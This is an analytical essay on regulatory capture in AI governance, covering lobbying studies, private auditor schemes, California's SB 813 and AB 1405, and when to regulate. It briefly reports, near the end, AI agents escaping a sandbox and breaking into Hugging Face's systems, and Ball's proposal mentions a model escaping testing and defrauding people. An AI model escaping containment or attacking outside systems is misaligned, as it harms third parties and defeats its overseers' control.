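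An agency that never hired from industry might not understand what it was regulating. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is most likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources, and AI has all three features. The same conditions make officials depend on the industry for expertise. Wei and colleagues report that companies have paid for some technical posts in Congress. A former congressional staffer told them that more technical expertise makes offices somewhat less likely to pursue the most extreme kinds of regulation. That effect could reflect either capture or a better understanding of the subject.

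Framing is even harder to guard against. The same staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, where they know far more than anyone else, and compared arguing with them to debating the military about its own statistics. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which become the starting point for the law.

The reward in the model has no effect on this kind of influence. It pays inspectors to reveal evidence they would rather hide, but an inspector who has come to see a worrying test result as normal does not think there is anything to hide.

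### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from governments, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as lobbying meetings) in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control over what information reaches officials in nine.

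The counts show what well-placed people had noticed, which is useful because most of this influence happens in private. However, they do not measure how well any channel works. The sample was small and not random, and people shown a ready-made list tend to mention the items on it. Most interviewees were worried about the industry's influence but did not believe that it had captured American AI policy. At the time, no government in the US, UK or EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the interviews provide little evidence about inspectors.

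In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. A group of experts had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The most common narrative in defence of the industry, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. They also found ten cases of revolving doors, six of them in the United States.

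Those numbers depend heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed each disagreement and dropped the instances they could not agree on.

The bigger problem is that the list includes much that is not capture in the strict sense, such as hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment and ignoring existing laws. A company that breaks a privacy law may well be harming the public, but it has not necessarily influenced a regulator. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether regulatory outcomes were affected. But in their summary for the public, they call the instances "249 cases fitting capture patterns", which many readers will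 take to mean 249 captured regulators. The list is better used as a guide to what an investigator might look for.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the written comments that American agencies usually invite before they make a rule, a channel that leaves a complete record. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract and help sort the sources that each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This suggests that companies were not swamping regulators with technical evidence through this channel.

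Companies did not cite themselves unusually often. Just 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, accounted for more than half of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, however, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that public comments alone are a means of capture. That seems right, but the citation count doesn't measure the advantage that matters most in Laffont and Tirole's model, the ability to withhold evidence. A developer can describe its own systems without citing anything, and it can omit an alarming test result without leaving a trace in the comment. It can also make its case in a private meeting.

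The study also did not measure whether comments changed any rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's work on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. But they also cite research finding that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. Even a rule that matched a company's comment word for word would not prove capture, because the company might have been right.

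To show capture in the strict sense, a researcher would need to compare a regulator's decision with the one that would have served the public best, and show that industry caused the difference. None of the three studies makes that comparison. The closest example so far may be the history of SB 53, where an independent expert report provides a rough benchmark, but it concerns a legislature, not an agency.

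### What might keep an inspector honest

The usual remedies try to make proof more likely or bribery less rewarding, and the example shows how far one can make up for the other. If p is the chance that the inspector finds proof about a low-cost developer, the same steps as before give

s₂ = 6/(3 − p(1 − k)).

The net benefit also depends only on p(1 − k), the chance of finding proof multiplied by the share of a bribe that goes to waste.

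Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before they can work for companies they have regulated, reduce k because a job in two years is worth less than one today. They may also reduce p, because people with the right skills will be less willing to join the agency. If a cooling-off period cut k from ½ to ¼ but made recruits so much worse that p fell from ½ to ⅓, the state would gain nothing. Enforcement is another weakness. Laffont and Tirole cite the view that conflict-of-interest laws are almost impossible to enforce unless an official breaks them flagrantly. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that the offices reviewing such conflicts often do not know the AI industry well enough to recognise them.

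In-house expertise raises p, the chance of proof. With k at ½, raising p from ½ to ¾ lifts the standard for high-cost developers from 2.18 to 2.29 and is worth about $300 million per developer. Wei and colleagues recommend funding this expertise through bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards. But it is worth nothing if the experts can sell their silence at full value, and most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or hope to. Building a staff with other loyalties takes years, which is one argument for setting up an agency early.

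The state can keep overseers honest at almost no cost by using more than one. Suppose two inspectors see the same proof, and the state promises a bonus to either one who reports what the other has hidden. To keep the proof hidden, the developer then has to pay each inspector more than the bonus. With k at ½ and the standard at 2.4, a bonus of just over $1.44 billion makes these bribes too expensive. Both inspectors then report, so the state never has to pay the bonus. The scheme fails if the inspectors trust each other, because only one of them can collect the bonus and they can agree to share a bribe instead. Private auditors would be doubtful as second inspectors if the developer paid them.

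California, New York and Illinois already oversee many of the same developers. If officials in one state go easy on a company, officials in another can embarrass them. A federal law that pre-empted the states would remove this check and leave a developer with only one agency to win over. This is a drawback even when the federal standard is as strict as the states'.

Open records let outsiders do some of the checking. In a companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1989) model consumers and journalists as watchdogs who can take proof of a favour to court, where a judge can overturn the decision and punish the agency. For AI, that could mean publishing officials' meetings with companies and the reasons for each decision. Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency would be enough. One had been to dinners that pushed the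 limits on gifts as far as possible. Some test results are also too dangerous to publish, since an attacker could use them to learn what a model can do. Watchdogs also face Olson's problem, because whoever spends months reading an agency's files does it for everyone's benefit.

The last option is to give the agency less to decide. Laffont and Tirole point out that restricting a regulator makes sense only if the legislature does not fully trust it. American agencies that regulate electricity companies, for example, may set the companies' prices but may not give them money. In the numerical example, if the inspector keeps the whole of a bribe, using an inspector is no better than fixing the standards at 6 and 2 regardless of what the inspector finds. If the inspector keeps only half, fixed standards would waste about $550 million per developer.

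Fixed rules are especially awkward for AI because they go out of date quickly. A required test, for example, may stop distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones. If the agency isn't allowed to rewrite the test, the legislature has to, which gives lobbyists another chance to influence it, as they have with SB 53's thresholds.

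## Private auditors and licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested having private firms write and enforce detailed rules, to keep the rules up to date without leaving them to an agency. The government would judge the firms by their results.

### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write workable rules for AI, while the industry bodies that have the skill do not answer to voters. Their scheme works as follows:

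1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes.
3. Every developer has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch.
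4. The regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations.
5. The government checks the results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on the level of safety, which the government fixes for all of them. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investment in better ways of checking AI systems. In the numerical example, if new methods cut a low-cost developer's θ from 1 to 0.8, the best standard would rise from 6 to 7.5, and the net benefit from $36 billion to $45 billion.

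Their most detailed example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which tries to make models produce harmful output. Nobody can yet quantify this risk, so a group of experts would award the licences. They would judge whether a company's tests justify "high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists make certain toxins, and decide what "high confidence" means. That would give the experts much the same discretion as an ordinary agency, so developers and red-teaming companies would both have reason to seek their favour.

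### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, builds on this proposal but makes joining voluntary for developers. A government commission licenses the private regulators. A developer that joins must meet its regulator's technical standards and pass a yearly audit. In return, victims cannot sue it in tort, the law of wrongful injury, for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The developer remains liable for its own conduct, such as when a model it is testing escapes and defrauds people. It also loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

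Ball opposes a central agency partly for political reasons. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, who are among the best-organised groups in American politics. An agency with broad powers over frontier AI would be a "legal chokepoint" where all of them could press for rules that slow AI down. A profession might demand that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with its work. Ball thinks elected politicians should settle such conflicts publicly.

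This argument is good against an agency with a broad mandate but weaker against one that only collects incident reports, because such an agency could do little for a doctors' lobby. Ball's own commission could license private regulators, investigate them and revoke their licences, but it could not make general rules. It would still be a single body for AI companies to pressure, and they would care a great deal about who sat on it. The groups Ball worries about could also still lobby the legislature, where opponents of AI safety bills have already had much success.

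A voluntary scheme also limits how strict a private regulator can be. Suppose a low-cost developer in the numerical example would otherwise spend nothing on safety, and protection from lawsuits is worth $16 billion to it. Meeting level 4 costs $16 billion, so the developer will refuse to join any scheme that demands more, although the best standard is level 6.

### The most lenient regulator

The main objection to both schemes is that developers will choose whichever regulator demands least. A low-cost developer saves $11 billion by reaching level 5 instead of level 6, far more than it could save by choosing a cheaper audit. A regulator that quietly accepts level 5 will attract clients, and its stricter competitors will have to lower their standards or close.

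The government can stop this only if it can tell level 5 from level 6. Otherwise every regulator can claim that its clients comply, and the government will never catch a lenient one.

The government must also be willing to revoke a regulator's licence. Hadfield and Clark say this requires technical expertise in government, several competing regulators in each field and clients who can easily switch regulators. They suggest the government might cap each regulator's market share. If one regulator oversaw most of the industry, revoking its licence would leave most developers without oversight, so the government would probably hesitate to do it.

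Even a credible threat to revoke a regulator's licence may not be enough to keep it strict if it has few clients, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. Suppose a regulator has n equally profitable clients, and one will leave unless the regulator overlooks a violation. If the regulator is strict, it loses 1/n of its business, whereas if it is lenient, it loses all of its business with probability q, the chance that the government finds out and revokes its licence. Strictness is therefore more profitable only if q is greater than 1/n. The chance of revocation must be above 2% for a regulator with 50 clients and above 50% for one with two.

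Having many clients doesn't always keep an auditor independent, because the person who makes the decision may depend on just one. Enron provided less than 1% of the revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, but it mattered far more to the partners who handled its account.

Ball tries to give careful developers a reason to avoid regulators known to be lax. When a regulator loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. But the same rule gives every client a reason to lobby against revocation. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct, so a mildly lax regulator might keep its licence for years.

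The government could also pay private regulators for good work. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares ways of doing this in a model of competing regulators and AI companies. Rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies learn to behave well whenever their regulator monitors them closely. The regulator then earns nothing from close monitoring and stops investing in it. The paper recommends paying regulators unless the government finds they missed something they should have caught, which works only if the government sometimes checks for itself.

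A regulator's income should not depend on its client's goodwill. A developer that chooses and pays its own regulator can pressure it without offering a bribe, just by saying it might hire a different one next year.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which already required heavily polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial of a different system. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

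- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of money from the plant.
- Independent engineers went back to some plants, again chosen at random, and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. An implausible number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

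Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest at the plants with the new rules. The difference therefore came from the incentives and not just from choosing better auditors.

Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator could shut them down or have their water and electricity cut off. Honest audits might have changed little without that power.

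The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Its two years may also have been too short for plants and auditors to find new ways to collude. But the regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

More inspections alone would probably have achieved less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports a related experiment in Gujarat in which doubling the rate of inspections hardly reduced pollution. The extra inspections went to randomly chosen plants and found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator targeted itself. A system that assigns auditors at random should therefore still let them decide what to examine.

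### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, are a close precedent for regulatory markets. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised certain private rating agencies, and rules for banks and investment funds relied on their grades. Banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies. A bank could show a planned deal to several agencies, learn what rating each was likely to give, and hire only those whose ratings it liked.

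*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that Moody's gave its highest rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector companies in the United States had that rating in early 2010. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, a failure rate that is hard to attribute to bad luck.

Some of this was honest error, since the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An independent agency with the same model would have made the same mistake. But Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 securities backed by pools of debt in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* and found that a leading agency often gave AAA ratings to a larger share of a deal than its own model supported. The deals with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

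Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as Fitch took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings of companies rose and became worse at predicting default. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to improve regulatory methods, but the rating agencies' customers wanted high ratings rather than accurate ones.

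The threat of revocation was not credible either. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominated the market, and all three kept their recognition after the crash. Standard & Poor's later paid a settlement of about $1.4 billion, and Moody's paid one of about $860 million.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign rating agencies to new deals, much as the Gujarat trial assigned auditors. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and left banks free to choose their agencies. So Congress and the SEC did not adopt the remedy that worked in Gujarat, even though a financial crisis had given it an unusually good political chance.

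### Risk without a meter

The Gujarat trial relied on an agreed way to measure pollution, so an engineer could catch a false report by taking another reading from the same chimney. In AI safety, two honest and competent red teams can test the same model and find different dangers, so a second test cannot easily show whether the first auditor lied or missed a danger by chance.

Rechecking an auditor's work would still be effective for facts that a second person can confirm. An inspector could repeat a test on a saved copy of the model, or check who has access to its weights. It is therefore easier to hold AI auditors to an honest account of what a developer did than to a correct estimate of the remaining risk.

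Governments can create a metric, but it may measure the wrong thing. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which developers need at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Anyone can recheck those percentages, but a developer can train its model to pass such a test, and the test doesn't measure whether thieves could steal the model.

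Accident records are not much help either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The careful developer has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and the careless developer has an 82% chance, so the government would probably see two perfect records. Bad mortgage ratings similarly looked fine as long as house prices rose.

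Random assignment and a common pool for fees are the parts of the Gujarat system that carry over best, because they do not require a meter. The obstacle is a shortage of people to do the audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies that build it. It recommends a public register of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell to a client. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.

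*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that publishing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays. Publishing the terms would be easier to adopt than a common pool but probably less effective. Investors knew before 2008 that banks paid for their own ratings, and many relied on them anyway. However, a pool that changed auditors every year would expose a developer's secrets to more outsiders. Assigning each auditor for several years would reduce that risk while still preventing the developer from choosing a lenient one.

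### What California adopted

Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. In a press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, as the bill's source.

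SB 813 was originally much closer to that proposal. In 2025, the bill would have had the Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI models, according to the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The state would have had weak control over the private bodies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Attorney General could not have modified the bodies' plans for managing risk, and those applying for a license would have audited their own independence from the industry.

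Legislators removed the presumption and later dropped a proposed state commission that would have overseen the scheme. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives that job to the existing Government Operations Agency. By January 2028, the agency must set criteria for recognising auditors as "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help write the criteria for its own auditors.

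Under SB 813, no developer has to hire one of these organisations. A developer that wants an audit chooses the auditor and pays it at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This prevents a problem seen in mortgage ratings, where an agency could lose its fee by being strict. However, a developer can still pay a strict auditor in full and hire a different one the following year.

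AB 1405 governs the auditors themselves. From January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering with the agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the final rules on conflicts of interest:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee for the audit does not count as one.
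- An auditor may not evaluate its own work.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with a developer while helping to audit it.
- Nobody may work on the audit if they had a major role in its subject matter at the developer in the previous 12 months.

Licensed accountants do not have to follow these rules if they comply with their own profession's standards.

An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the final law lets them accept one the day after they finish. This may be the most important omission, since job prospects can sway an inspector more than bribes do. The amendments do not show who asked for the change. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had recorded no formal opposition to the bill, only a letter in which the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that audits were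 costly and the field was still developing.

| Scheme | Must the firm take part? | Who chooses the auditor or regulator? | Who pays? | What does a lenient one risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | The developer | The developer | Its licence |
| Ball | No | The developer | Developers or donors | Its licence, and its clients' protection |
| Gujarat trial | Yes | The researchers, at random | A common pool | Lower pay after a recheck |
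| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | The developer | Its recognition or registration |

Losing registration under AB 1405 would hurt an auditor because it could no longer sell these audits in California. But the agency is unlikely to learn that an auditor was lenient, because the auditor is required to give its report to the developer but not to the state or the public, and the law provides for investigations after complaints but not for random rechecks. An employee of the auditor may well be the only person in a position to complain, and AB 1405 protects such employees from retaliation.

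Developers gain little from either law. Under SB 813, an audit used in a lawsuit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit may help a developer show that it was careful, but it may also help a victim show that the developer ignored a warning, since AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe every deficiency it finds. A developer worried about lawsuits might prefer not to have the audit. California's new auditors may therefore find more of their clients through Illinois, where yearly audits become mandatory in 2028.

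## Learning about risks while the industry gains political power

Illinois will start requiring audits in 2028, and California will start registering auditors in 2029. Lawmakers will know more about AI's risks by then, but the developers will probably be richer and better connected politically. Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that every new industry poses this problem.

Regulators face a political version of the Collingridge dilemma. Many effects of a new technology appear only when people use it, so regulators learn by letting the industry grow. But growth also gives the industry the means to block the rules that regulators eventually want. If a government knew the best rules from the start, it could impose them while the industry was still weak. Callander describes this as a race between policymakers and the rise of a new interest group. Callander's chapter is a short argument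 without a formal model or data. Its one example of such a rise is the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

### Four sources of power

A company's market value does not translate directly into political power. In Callander's account, which builds on Olson, an interest group is powerful if it can deliver votes to politicians, and that depends on:

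- numbers, meaning how many voters work in the industry, its suppliers and its customers
- message, meaning how much the public sympathises with it
- money
- coverage, meaning whether its voters live where the electoral system makes them count.

The AI industry of late 2026 has plenty of money but a poor message, since most voters expect AI to do more harm than good. Data centres and chip factories bring jobs to many districts, which should help the industry with numbers and coverage, but the data centres have also turned many towns against it. Callander expects policymakers to lose control as an industry grows, but the AI industry's growth has so far brought it opposition as well as money. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections left Democrats, who seem eager to investigate tech companies, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats.

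The list also leaves out a government's dependence on an industry. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, President Trump sees AI as an engine of the American stock market. A president who believes this has a reason to protect AI companies even if they deliver no votes.

### How early firms lock in their approach

The first firms in a market are also the first to gain political influence. If a newcomer threatens to overtake them with a different technology, they can lobby for standards that favor their own. Newcomers who expect this will stay close to the established approach, so that nobody can turn the rules against them. Callander concludes that an industry may settle on whichever approach came first and leave better ones unexplored.

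A law requiring developers to monitor their models' written reasoning would suit companies whose models reason in words, but it would exclude a safer design that worked some other way. An industry can also settle on one technology because it has more practice with it, and that practice at least improves the technology. Callander sees no such benefit when an industry settles on a technology because of politics.

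### When learning favours delay and when it favours speed

Callander's argument builds on three models that give regulators very different advice.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) recommend slow adoption. In their model, a new technology speeds up economic growth but may prove disastrous, and some industries that adopt it cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, and more industries should adopt it. In an illustrative calculation, they assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster, and a 50% chance that an industry that adopts it cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Faster growth calls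 for more caution because a more capable technology does more damage, and because a short delay matters less when the long-run gains are larger.

Their advice depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Under that assumption, people learn as much by waiting as by adopting the technology, and they take less risk.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that only use reveals harm. There are two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit of b per period, but with probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The more widely people use the technology in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the damage before the second. If they can stop using it at that point, full adoption is worthwhile when

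b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0,

where δ is the weight on the second period. The last term is the value of continuing with a technology that has proved safe.

With invented figures of $10 billion for b and $30 billion for d, and both periods counted equally, adoption without learning pays only if the chance of harm is below 33%. With learning, it pays up to 50%, because the information gained is worth the risk of a bad first period.

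If nobody can reverse adoption, learning makes optimists more cautious and mild pessimists bolder:

| Chance of harm | Best first-period adoption without learning | With learning, reversible | With learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |

(The January 2024 draft has some slips in its algebra, so these figures come from working out the payoffs directly.)

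Gans treats reversibility as a fact about the technology. Callander points out that it also depends on politics, since a regulator who discovers harm may no longer have the power to stop it. In the example with a 35% chance of harm, a regulator who expects to be able to stop will allow full adoption, expecting an average gain of $6 billion. If the industry has become too powerful to stop, the average is a loss of $1 billion. A regulator who foresaw this would have limited adoption to about half.

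Regulators could avoid much of this trouble if the companies told them what they know. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, explain why competing firms may not. In their model, an established firm and several newcomers all know how good a new technology is, and a regulator has to decide whether to allow it. The newcomers earn nothing today, so each will recommend any technology that would win it the market, however harmful. The established firm has a business to lose, so it will not recommend a harmful technology, but it will also stay silent about a good one if a competitor would win with it.

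A regulator who is inclined to refuse can therefore believe only the established firm. If ten firms are equally likely to win the new market, the established firm recommends the technology at most 10% of the time, and more competitors make approval even rarer. Callander and Li cite the example of FM radio in the 1930s. RCA, the dominant broadcaster, told the American regulator that FM would interfere with existing stations and television, and the resulting restrictions held FM back for more than a decade.

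If the regulator is inclined to approve, competition instead makes it approve harmful technologies more often. That case is closer to American AI policy, where developers generally need no permission to release a model. The regulator in the theoretical model, unlike Baron and Myerson's, cannot pay firms for honesty or commit to a policy in advance. It also cannot check any of the firms' claims, so tests that an outsider can repeat would reduce the problem, which is another argument for audits.

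### Acting early or waiting

The running example can show what a government gives up by waiting. As before, the figures are invented and in billions of dollars. A single low-cost developer spends s² a year to reach safety level s and would spend nothing without a law. Each unit of safety now prevents harm worth either 6 or 18 a year, with equal odds, and the government will learn which after a year.

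If the government acts now, it has to use the average of 12 and set a standard of 6. The net benefit is then 0 if the risk is low and 72 if it is high, or 36 a year on average. An informed government would set a standard of 3 if the risk is low and 9 if it is high, for net benefits of 9 and 81, or 45 a year on average.

Over ten years, the rough rule is worth 360 if nobody ever changes it. The better rule lasts only nine years and passes with probability p, so waiting is worth 405p. Acting early is better unless p is above 89%. More generally, if E is the yearly value of the early rule, B that of the better one and T the number of years left after a one-year wait, acting early wins if

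p < (E/B) × (1 + 1/T).

| Yearly value of the early rule | Acting early wins if the better rule's chance of passing is below |
|---|---|
| 36 | 89% |
| 25 | 62% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 0 or less | Never |

Waiting can be the worse choice even if a law is certain to pass, because the industry may weaken the law first. In the lobbying model, a government that cares equally about welfare and contributions sets the standard at half the best level. An informed government under that pressure would choose 1.5 or 4.5, worth 33.75 a year on average. The rough rule is based on a guess but is worth more, at 36 a year.

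The comparison assumes that the early rule would certainly pass, which the 2024 veto of SB 1047 shows is doubtful. If the early rule had an even chance of passing, acting early would be preferable as long as the better rule's chance was below 44%. The choice therefore depends less on the industry's current strength than on how much that strength will grow by next year.

### The case against early rules

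Opponents of early legislation would say that 36 is far too high a value for a guess. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that lawmakers cannot know enough to regulate a technology that changes quickly. To write good rules for self-driving cars, for example, they would need to understand the sensors, the local roads, and how much risk people in different places will accept. Some of that knowledge comes only from trial and error. If lawmakers aim at the wrong danger, an early AI law could be worthless or harmful, and in that case waiting is right regardless of the politics.

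A separate objection to acting early is that technology-specific laws go out of date but are hard to repeal, and that agencies avoid updating their rules because the procedure has become so slow and legally risky. In the example, waiting can be better than acting early only because the early rule is hard to revise. If the government could revise it as easily as pass a new one, the rough rule would add a year of benefit without preventing a better rule later. A law with a review date therefore answers part of the objection, though each review also gives lobbyists another chance to influence it.

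Early rules can also protect established firms. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, warns that overly prescriptive rules can lock in existing technologies and business models, and notes that newcomers often drive innovation in digital markets. It prefers broad principles combined with guidance. Broad principles stay useful longer than detailed rules, but they leave more to the regulator's discretion, which makes influence over the regulator more valuable.

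*Law Proofing the Future* proposes relying on general law, such as negligence and fraud law, which courts can apply to any technology. This approach avoids most prediction errors, but it depends on liability, which is weakest for catastrophes.

### When a good policy strengthens the wrong side

A rule that is good when judged alone can still lead to worse rules later. Acemoglu and Robinson (2013), in *Economics versus Politics*, criticise economists for recommending that governments fix every market failure they can. In their two-period framework, policy in the first period changes who has power in the second, which determines the next policy. A government should therefore consider a policy's effect on later policy as well as its immediate gain.

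Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is trade unions. A union that pushes up its members' wages distorts the labour market, so economists often advise limiting its power. But unions have also helped to create democracies and counterbalanced employers' influence. Workers join partly for the higher wages, so a policy that removes the wage gain also shrinks the union, and employers who were already powerful may then get worse policies passed. Acemoglu and Robinson present this as an illustration and say more systematic evidence is needed. They think the danger is greatest when a policy strengthens a group that already dominates or weakens one that holds it in check.

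An AI licence that only three rich companies could obtain might make today's models safer, but it would also leave those companies with fewer rivals and more money for lobbying. Suppose such a licence adds $2 billion a year to the public's net benefit but makes politicians more dependent on the companies, so that the weight on welfare in the lobbying model falls from 3 to 1. A low-cost developer's standard then drops from 4.5 to 3, which lowers welfare by $6.75 billion a year.

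The same reasoning can favour a rule that looks wasteful. Compulsory audits create a profession that depends on them for income, so auditors would have a reason to organise against repeal. They would also defend audits that had stopped being useful.

### An early agency or a divided industry

Callander proposes two ways to keep market power from becoming political power. One is to give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. Opponents in Congress would then need 60 Senate votes to take that authority away, so the obstacles that now block new AI laws would protect the agency. Callander suggests finance might look very different if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the misconduct of the 2000s.

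The agency could be new, or Congress could name an existing one, which would stop companies and activists from seeking out whichever agency suits them. Congress would also have to decide who should staff it, since lawyers, economists and engineers would regulate differently.

Creating an agency early is attractive because lawmakers only have to decide who will write the rules before they know what the right rules are. But Senate rules do not stop a president from appointing a head who refuses to enforce anything, and industry can capture the agency itself, as Callander acknowledges.

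The other proposal is to shape the industry so that no company combines all the sources of power. The government might separate the businesses with the most money from those with the most jobs and the most popular products. It could also choose between regulating the general-purpose models and regulating the apps built on them, based partly on how each would divide the industry. Lawmakers would need to be careful, because in Laufer and colleagues' model, a safety rule for specialists alone can leave products less safe.

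A law breaking up AI companies would probably be harder to pass than most safety laws, so it is an odd remedy for a government that fears it is too weak to regulate. The industry is also already divided, as its spending on the 2026 elections showed.

Keeping the industry divided may be more realistic. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that Republican senator Josh Hawley objects to proposals that he says would exempt AI companies from antitrust law and let them work together. An exemption might help the companies agree to slow down, but it would also make joint lobbying easier.

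Callander also hopes that a politically divided industry would reveal more of what it knows through lobbying. This is hard to reconcile with Callander and Li's finding that regulators learn less from firms as market competition increases. Both can be true only if the companies disagree politically for reasons other than market competition, or if they can prove what they say.

### Whether accidents reopen the door

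An accident can give regulators both evidence and public support. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. The agents had escaped from a sandbox, a supposedly sealed environment, so even learning about risks in the lab endangered outsiders. In Gans's model, the regulator waits for this kind of warning and then ends the use of the harmful technology.

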